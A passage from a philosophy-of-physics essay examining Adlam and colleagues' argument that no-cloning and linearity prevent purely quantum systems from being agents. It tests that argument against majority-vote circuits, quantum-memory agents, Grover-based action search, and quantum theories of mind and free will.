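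Perfect information about the input doesn't solve the problem either, because Lamport's result about slow yes-or-no decisions still applies. *On the Glitch Phenomenon* (2017) attributes the delay to the device's continuous behaviour and adds that noise can't rule it out. A quantum circuit with a fixed running time finishes on schedule, but its weight is split between the answers. The classical device has an advantage when the actions aren't nearly tied. If it has read $p = 0.75$ from a register, it can pick the better action without error, while a quantum circuit with a finite number of copies always leaves some weight on the worse one.

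The votes in the majority circuit are easy to count because the agent's goal defines success. *Quantum majority vote* (Buhrman, Linden and colleagues, 2022) studies a harder task. Each of $n$ qubits is in one of two unknown orthogonal states, and the circuit has to output the more common state. When the vote may be close, the best possible fidelity for the hardest input exceeds 1/2 only by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. When at least five-sixths of the qubits are sure to agree, the fidelity approaches 1, with an error proportional to $1/n$. Picking a qubit at random would guarantee only 5/6. A purely quantum process can therefore output the majority state almost perfectly without a known basis, provided that the majority is large.

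Quantum memory can make it easier to tell which action is better. Lumbreras and colleagues construct classical environments in which every classical world-model with a finite memory fails along some possible course of events. Either the model comes to rate the actions as nearly equal when one is clearly better, or it recommends a worse action at least half the time. A model whose memory is a single three-level quantum system always ranks the best action first. However, this result is about what a memory can represent. The model outputs a definite observation and reward at every step, so it isn't purely quantum, and something else still has to work out the best action and carry it out.

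### Whether unequal weights amount to a choice

Adlam and colleagues' other objection also applies to the majority circuit. With $p = 3/4$ and eleven test copies, the circuit does nothing with a weight of 0.966 and flips the qubit with a weight of 0.034. Without measurement or decoherence, it does both every time, whereas a person who chooses well 96.6% of the time does only one thing on each occasion.

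*Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers* (Laux and Cavalcanti, 2026) describes a circuit, run on an IBM quantum processor, that records whether a qubit is 0 or 1 and then bets that a later reading of the same qubit will be 1. Between the readings, a rotation gives the qubit a 3/4 chance of keeping its value. The minimum stake equals the chance of winning, so the best stake is 1/4 after a 0 and 3/4 after a 1. The processor placed the correct stake 91.8% of the time after a 0 and 98.7% of the time after a 1.

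Laux and Cavalcanti worked out this policy beforehand, and the circuit follows it without calculating any probabilities or utilities. It therefore doesn't meet the comparison condition, and also relies on a known basis. The qubit starts entangled with another, so the circuit places both bets in superposition. In about half of the runs, further operations then undo everything the circuit has done. Laux and Cavalcanti leave these runs out when they score the bets, because the final registers don't represent a completed bet. In the other runs, a measurement produces a definite stake.

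This supports Adlam and colleagues when the weight is evenly divided, as it is between the two bets. Nothing in the coherent circuit singles out one stake as its choice. Near a tie, nothing in the majority circuit singles out one action either. But with $p = 3/4$ and 101 test copies, the weight on the worse action is less than one in a million, and no practical test could distinguish the result from that of a circuit that had applied only the better action.

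If giving any weight to the worse action meant that a system had not made a choice, ordinary agents would fail too, because every transistor and nerve cell has some tiny quantum amplitude for doing the wrong thing. That amplitude never disappears in an Everettian universe, where Adlam and colleagues accept that agents exist. They therefore need a threshold for how much weight the worse action can have. A purely quantum system with enough copies can meet any threshold short of perfection when one action is clearly better.

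### Many copies as a classical resource

Adlam and colleagues could make the better reply that an unlimited supply of identical copies is already a classical resource. An agent with enough copies could measure them and write down a description of the state, which it could then copy freely. For qubits, the best estimate from $N$ copies has an average fidelity of $(N+1)/(N+2)$, which is 0.917 for 10 copies, 0.990 for 100 and 0.999 for 1,000. Scarani and colleagues explain that this is also the highest average fidelity clones can have when a machine turns $N$ copies into an unlimited number.

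Bae and Acín, in *Asymptotic quantum cloning is state estimation* (2006), proved that the link between unlimited cloning and state estimation holds for any set of pure states. Anyone who has estimated a state can prepare unlimited copies of the estimate. To prove the converse, they used the fact that one system can't be entangled in the same way with an unlimited number of others. If a machine produces unlimited clones, the process that creates each clone must therefore destroy any entanglement the original had with other systems. Every such process is equivalent to measuring the original and preparing a new state according to the result.

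Their proof deals with an unlimited number of clones made from a fixed number of originals. The agent's environment contains many originals, a case Chiribella and D'Ariano cover in *Quantum information becomes classical when distributed to many users*. They show that any process that shares quantum information equally among $M$ recipients is close to one that measures the input and announces the result, with a difference that shrinks at least as fast as $1/M$. Someone who receives one of ten clones of a qubit and tries to tell which process produced it will be wrong at least 45% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The bound doesn't depend on the number of originals. *Generic emergence of classical features in quantum Darwinism* (2013) similarly concludes that, as the number of recipients grows, the best way to share correlations is to make a measurement and pass on the result.

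Extra copies make states easier for the agent to tell apart. Two states with probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 of being 0 can have an overlap of 0.866, which makes them hard to distinguish. Batches of 50 copies have an overlap of less than 0.001, so they almost meet the requirement of Nielsen and Chuang's theorem that control states be orthogonal. Decoherence also gives an agent distinguishable states, but it does so by driving systems into a preferred basis. Using many copies works badly only when the states are very similar, which is when the actions may be nearly tied.

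This reply is largely successful, but it changes the argument. The cloning results show that many copies are about as useful as classical information, but not that anything in the majority circuit has been measured or has decohered. The circuit evolves unitarily throughout, so it is purely quantum by Adlam and colleagues' definition. They wanted to show that such a system fails the selection condition even with unlimited copies, which is false if selection only has to be reliable rather than exact.

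They could withdraw the concession and argue that a real environment hardly ever supplies thousands of qubits in the same unknown state. The argument would then depend on no-cloning, and linearity would add little as a separate obstacle. Ghose (2026) already uses the argument in roughly this way in *What Kind of World Supports Darwinian Evolution?*. Ghose cites both no-cloning and linearity, but concludes that heredity needs records that can be copied. A system that encounters each unknown state only once has no such records and can't take a majority vote either.

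## What the quantum argument means for theories of mind and for quantum machines

Most proposals for quantum agents and quantum minds combine quantum-coherent parts with measurements, senses or surroundings that behave classically. What Adlam and colleagues' argument means for each proposal depends on where its classical parts are.

### Four kinds of agent and environment

In 2016 the physicists Dunjko, Taylor and Briegel classified pairings of agent and environment with two letters, using C for classical and Q for quantum. The first letter describes the agent and the second its environment.

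| Case | Agent | Environment | Verdict of Adlam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | Classical | Classical | Agency is possible |
| CQ | Classical | Quantum | Doubtful, because the agent can't copy unknown states |
| QC | Quantum | Classical | Turns into either CC or QQ |
| QQ | Quantum | Quantum | Agency is impossible |

The verdict on CQ seems too harsh. A physicist with a source of identical photons is a classical agent in a partly quantum environment. The physicist can't clone a photon, but can measure many of them and compare experiments using the written results. Measurement helps even with a single unknown qubit. In the task that was hard for the circuits, a classical agent could measure the qubit and flip it if the result was 1, which would always leave it in the state $|0\rangle$, although the set-up of Adlam and colleagues excludes such resets. The verdict does hold for an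 agent that wants to know in advance how several actions would affect one particular unknown state, because testing the first action generally disturbs the state.

Adlam and colleagues pose a dilemma about QC. Suppose a classical environment prepares spins that always point up or down. A small quantum agent may have no reference frame for determining which direction is up. The spins are then in unknown states for the agent, so it is no better off than in QQ. If the agent does know the basis, Adlam and colleagues hold that it isn't meaningfully different from a classical agent. This claim is doubtful, because a system can exchange information in a known basis and still use superpositions in between.

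### Machines with quantum parts

Lupu-Gladstein and colleagues come closest to studying a QQ agent in *Do qubits dream of entangled sheep?* (2020). They describe observations that produce no classical result, in which the agent's quantum memory either becomes entangled with a system or swaps states with it. They found that such an observation always disturbs the system at least as much as it informs the agent. Their account uses no measurement or fixed basis, but it also includes no deliberation, because they leave open how a quantum agent would decide and act on what it had sensed.

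Adlam and colleagues suggest that the steps after sensing may have to be classical, and cite a 2021 design by Kewming, Shrapnel and Milburn as an example. In a hybrid like this, measurement comes between sensing and deciding. The no-cloning theorem then doesn't prevent the classical part from comparing actions, but whether the classical part does compare them depends on how it works.

*Energetic advantages for quantum agents in online execution of complex strategies* (Thompson, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test of the dilemma. Its agents exchange classical symbols with the environment but have a quantum memory. In one example, Bob repeatedly asks Alice one of two yes-or-no questions, whether she is hungry or whether she likes sheep. Her answer must match her previous one if he repeats the question and must be random if he switches.

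A classical Alice needs two bits to remember the last question and her answer to it, but a quantum Alice needs only one qubit. She can store her answer about hunger as $|0\rangle$ or $|1\rangle$ and her answer about sheep as $|+\rangle$ or $|-\rangle$. When Bob asks his next question, she measures the qubit in that question's basis. The result matches her last answer if the question is the same and is random if it isn't.

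The smaller memory also saves energy. Erasing a bit takes at least $kT \ln 2$ of work, where $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, or about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature. Thompson and colleagues calculate that, for each question, the classical Alice needs at least twice this amount, while the quantum Alice can manage with half of what the classical Alice needs. Roughly, such savings are possible when a classical agent has to store distinctions that no series of questions could reveal with certainty. Kechrimparis, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantum Agents Can Change Which Strategies Are More Complex*, show that quantum memory can even reverse which of two strategies needs more memory.

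So a quantum agent that knows the basis can differ from a classical one in the memory and energy it needs, even if both behave identically. But Alice doesn't deliberate, because she follows a strategy that somebody chose beforehand. Her efficient memory would also hinder her if she tried, because the states $|0\rangle$ and $|+\rangle$ overlap, so no process can reliably copy a memory that might be in either. To work out how the conversation would go after each possible answer, she would need a classical record of what she remembers, and she would lose the saving by keeping one.

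Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Quantum AGI*, describe a general form of this difficulty. They consider AIXI, an idealised classical agent that weighs up every computable environment. To plan, it copies its memory into a scratch register and explores possible futures there. An agent whose memory is an unknown quantum state can't make this copy. The quantum agent in their model is partly classical, because everything it perceives is the classical result of a measurement, but it still can't copy whatever it keeps in an unknown quantum state.

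Engineers who build quantum agents usually include classical parts from the start. Sultanow, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Quantum Agents*, define a quantum agent as an autonomous system with quantum processors, classical control logic, a memory, and modules for perception and action. The first of their three prototypes uses Grover's search algorithm to choose among four actions, with the labels 00, 01, 10 and 11. It begins with an equal superposition of all four, then flips the sign of the correct action, which is 10, and finally reflects each amplitude about the average:

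$$\left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12\right) \to \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12, \tfrac12\right) \to (0, 0, 1, 0).$$

After the sign flip the average amplitude is 1/4, so the reflection turns 1/2 into 0 and −1/2 into 1. A measurement in the fixed basis of action labels then gives the label 10.

This agent doesn't deliberate, because its programmers wrote the correct answer into the circuit. Another prototype learns a policy for choosing among options with different rewards, which can be done without a model of the world. The third selects a method for encrypting images. Sultanow and colleagues don't claim that their prototypes outperform classical programs, and say that with so few options, checking each one classically is still competitive or better.

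A more ambitious version could deliberate. Its circuit could predict the outcome of each action and flip the sign of any action that scored above a threshold, instead of containing the answer. Each prediction would stay tied to its action's label. If one action in a million were good enough, Grover's algorithm would need about 785 rounds to find it, whereas trying actions one by one would take about half a million attempts on average. The agent could then raise the threshold and search again until it found nothing better. It would need a known basis for its actions and world-model, but its quantum parts would make the search much faster, so they wouldn't be redundant.

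Adlam and colleagues can reply that the agent still depends on a classical resource. The engineers who control a quantum computer choose its basis and prepare its inputs to match. If the computer had to take in unknown states at random from a quantum environment, its built-in basis wouldn't help. This limits what quantum machines can learn from their surroundings, but not how they can think about it afterwards.

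### Conscious collapses and private experiences

The argument about agency also bears on quantum theories of consciousness, because people usually deliberate about things they have experienced. If an experience is a quantum state that nothing can copy, it is hard to see how someone could use it to compare actions. Defenders of these theories don't seem to have answered Adlam and colleagues in print, but some replies follow from the defenders' earlier work.

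The best-known theory is Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose's Orch OR ("orchestrated objective reduction"). It concerns microtubules, tiny tubes of the protein tubulin inside cells. Hameroff and Penrose propose that tubulin molecules across many neurons enter a shared superposition of different shapes and stay coherent long enough to perform a quantum computation. When the superposition reaches a threshold that depends on gravity, they argue, it collapses in a way that no computer could calculate, and each collapse is a moment of conscious experience.

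Orch OR has no explicit account of deliberation. Adlam and colleagues think the most natural reading makes it a QC theory, with a quantum agent in a classical world, and they apply their dilemma to it. If the microtubules have no information about the basis in which their input is encoded, they can't copy a world-model. If they have that information and only turn basis states into other basis states, they are computing classically. If they have it and also create superpositions, Hameroff and Penrose have to explain how a coherent system stores information about a classical basis.

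The Grover example suggests that this last option is at least possible. Engineers supply the basis in a quantum computer, and ordinary nerve signals might do so in a brain. Hameroff and Penrose would still have to show that microtubules work this way and that the brain gains something from it, such as speed.

They could also reply that Orch OR isn't purely quantum, since every conscious moment involves a collapse. Neven, Read and Rees (2021), in *Do Robots powered by a Quantum Processor have the Freedom to swerve?*, offer a version that makes this reply easier to defend. They note that an experiment has ruled out one form of gravitational collapse, and propose that ordinary decoherence, which is much stronger, can take its place. They describe consciousness as what it is like for a system to end up in a single classical reality. Each conscious moment would then leave behind a classical state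 that the brain could copy. Decoherence happens almost everywhere, so Neven and colleagues are willing to accept that even atoms may have experiences.

Adlam and colleagues consider a similar split, in which consciousness is quantum and agency is classical. They object that the state left by a collapse doesn't carry enough information about the experience. In Orch OR the experience is the collapse itself, and different experiences could end in the same state.

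But an agent may not need a copy of its experience. To compare walking with taking the bus, the traveller needs a record that it is raining, not of what it was like to see the rain. The objection is stronger when feelings affect the decision. If the traveller avoids walking because getting wet felt miserable last time, some information about that feeling must have reached their memory.

Giacomo Mauro D'Ariano and Federico Faggin face a harder problem, because they identify a person's current experience with a pure quantum state. They use the no-cloning theorem to explain why experiences are private. To explain memory, they suggest that the brain prepares the same state many times in a "quantum buffer", measures these repeats, and stores an approximate description in classical memory. Adlam and colleagues question where the repeats come from, since the brain can't make them from one unknown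 state. If the brain always prepares experiences in a fixed basis, it can copy them, but then the theorem no longer explains why they are private.

D'Ariano and Faggin could answer that preparing a state again is different from copying it. A laser with fixed settings can emit many photons in the same state without copying any of them, and the state needn't belong to a basis that an observer knows. Perhaps the brain repeats an experience by repeating the process that produced it.

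However, this answer weakens the explanation of privacy. The settings of the process would be classical information, so a neuroscientist who discovered them could produce the same state in another system. The experience would be private only from people who didn't know the settings.

### Free will and chance

Robert Kane's account of free will requires some choices to be undetermined. The most important are "self-forming actions", in which a person has strong motives for two incompatible actions, such as doing what is right and doing what serves their own interest. In his account, quantum randomness helps settle the conflict.

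If the randomness entered only after the person had compared the actions, it would not create a problem with copying. But Kane places it throughout the effort to decide, as a series of small random nudges towards either option. Adlam and colleagues point out that people often think of a third option while they are deciding, which requires a new world-model. They ask how someone could do this while in a superposition of intending two different things.

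Kane can reply that a choice can be undetermined without the person being in such a superposition. Adlam and colleagues themselves describe the nudges as the result of many collapses, and a collapse leaves a system in a definite state, so someone who leans slightly towards honesty after twenty nudges can consider a third option in the ordinary way. The nudges also don't have to conflict with the selection condition, because a person torn between duty and self-interest may not rank either option below the other.

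A more familiar objection is that a choice settled by chance is just luck. Neven and colleagues give the example of a child who always picks vanilla ice cream. If a die decides instead, her flavour is less predictable, but she is no longer choosing it.

Kastner (2026), in *Agent Choice via Quantum Flux in Living Systems*, tries to replace chance with volition. Kastner imagines a bacterium that can go left or right and can measure the spins of three molecules along three directions. A result of "up" along any direction sends the bacterium right, and "down" sends it left. No law determines the result, so Kastner suggests that the bacterium itself can choose it.

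If the bacterium kept choosing "up" for the same state and the same measurement, the results would eventually violate the Born rule, which gives the probabilities of quantum measurements. Kastner argues that real cells avoid this problem. They contain so many molecules, and can be in so many states, that they can make the same choice repeatedly through different measurements on different states.

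This doesn't seem to work, because the Born rule also gives probabilities for a series of different measurements. Suppose a bacterium makes 20 unrelated measurements, each with a 50% chance of sending it right. The chance that all 20 do so is about one in a million, whether the measurements are of the same kind or all different. A bacterium that went right whenever it chose to would violate the rule just as badly if the measurements were all different, although the violation would be harder to detect. If nearby food instead put the molecules into states that made "right" very likely, the food would explain the bacterium's behaviour, leaving little for volition to explain.

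The no-cloning theorem is no obstacle to Kastner's bacterium, since Kastner assumes that the cell can make measurements and describes no comparison between the results of going left and right. Without such a comparison, the cell isn't an agent in the strict sense. Kastner also leaves open how the cell senses its options and how it brings about a particular measurement.

### Does the basis come before the agent?

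Adlam and colleagues think their argument helps to explain how agents arise in a quantum universe. In their account, decoherence first supplies a preferred basis, and agents become possible once systems can copy information in that basis. But Evans, in *Is quantum mechanics merely a theory for us?*, argues that the preferred basis depends on the kind of agent. If both are right, agents and the preferred basis depend on each other.

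One of Evans's starting points is an argument by the physicist Časlav Brukner that a single qubit can't be an observer. The same entangled state of two qubits can be written in two ways:

$$\frac{|00\rangle + |11\rangle}{\sqrt2} = \frac{|{+}{+}\rangle + |{-}{-}\rangle}{\sqrt2}.$$

The left side suggests that the second qubit has recorded whether the first is 0 or 1, and the right side suggests it has recorded whether the first is + or −. It can't hold both records, and nothing about the two qubits favours either. This supports Adlam and colleagues' view that a system doesn't model something just by becoming entangled with it.

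Decoherence can settle which record is the real one only relative to a division of the world into a system and its surroundings. Evans argues that agents' bodies and instruments determine where that division lies, which quantum mechanics leaves open. An instrument responds to only some variables, and people design their instruments to suit their own senses. Agents with similar bodies and tools, working at similar scales, therefore share a preferred basis, while a very different kind of agent might have another.

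This view helps explain how an agent could know the basis. The agent doesn't have to store a description of it, because its senses respond to some variables and not others. Someone looking at a bus sees it in one place and needs no information about superpositions of places. A theory such as Orch OR could use this answer, but only by giving the quantum agent classical senses.

The circle is fairly harmless if only the description depends on agents. Evans denies that agents cause decoherence, and says that physical systems also constrain how agents can interact with them. Long before agents existed, light was bouncing off rocks and carrying away information about the rocks' positions. People can describe those events using a division that suits human senses, just as geologists can estimate the height above sea level of a mountain that wore away before humans existed.

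The circle then becomes a requirement that, for every kind of agent, the division that suits its senses must pick out states stable enough for the agent to copy. Humans meet this requirement, but it doesn't explain why they exist instead of agents with a different division. It also leaves open whether several kinds of agent could share a universe while living in different classical worlds.

Evans sometimes makes a stronger claim, drawing on the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. On this view, decoherence depends on observers, and the structure of quantum phenomena emerges together with the agents who interact with it. Adlam and colleagues can't accept this without giving up their explanation of how agents arose, because a preferred basis can't have made the first agents possible if it didn't exist without them.

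The same difficulty is easier to see in *Quantum Physics in Neuroscience and Psychology*, an account of how the mind acts on the brain. On this account, an agent freely chooses which question to ask when it probes a physical system, including its own brain, and no known law governs the choice. If choosing a question also fixes the basis of the answer, a deliberating agent needs copyable information before it can compare possible questions. Answers to earlier questions could provide that information, except when the agent is choosing its first question.
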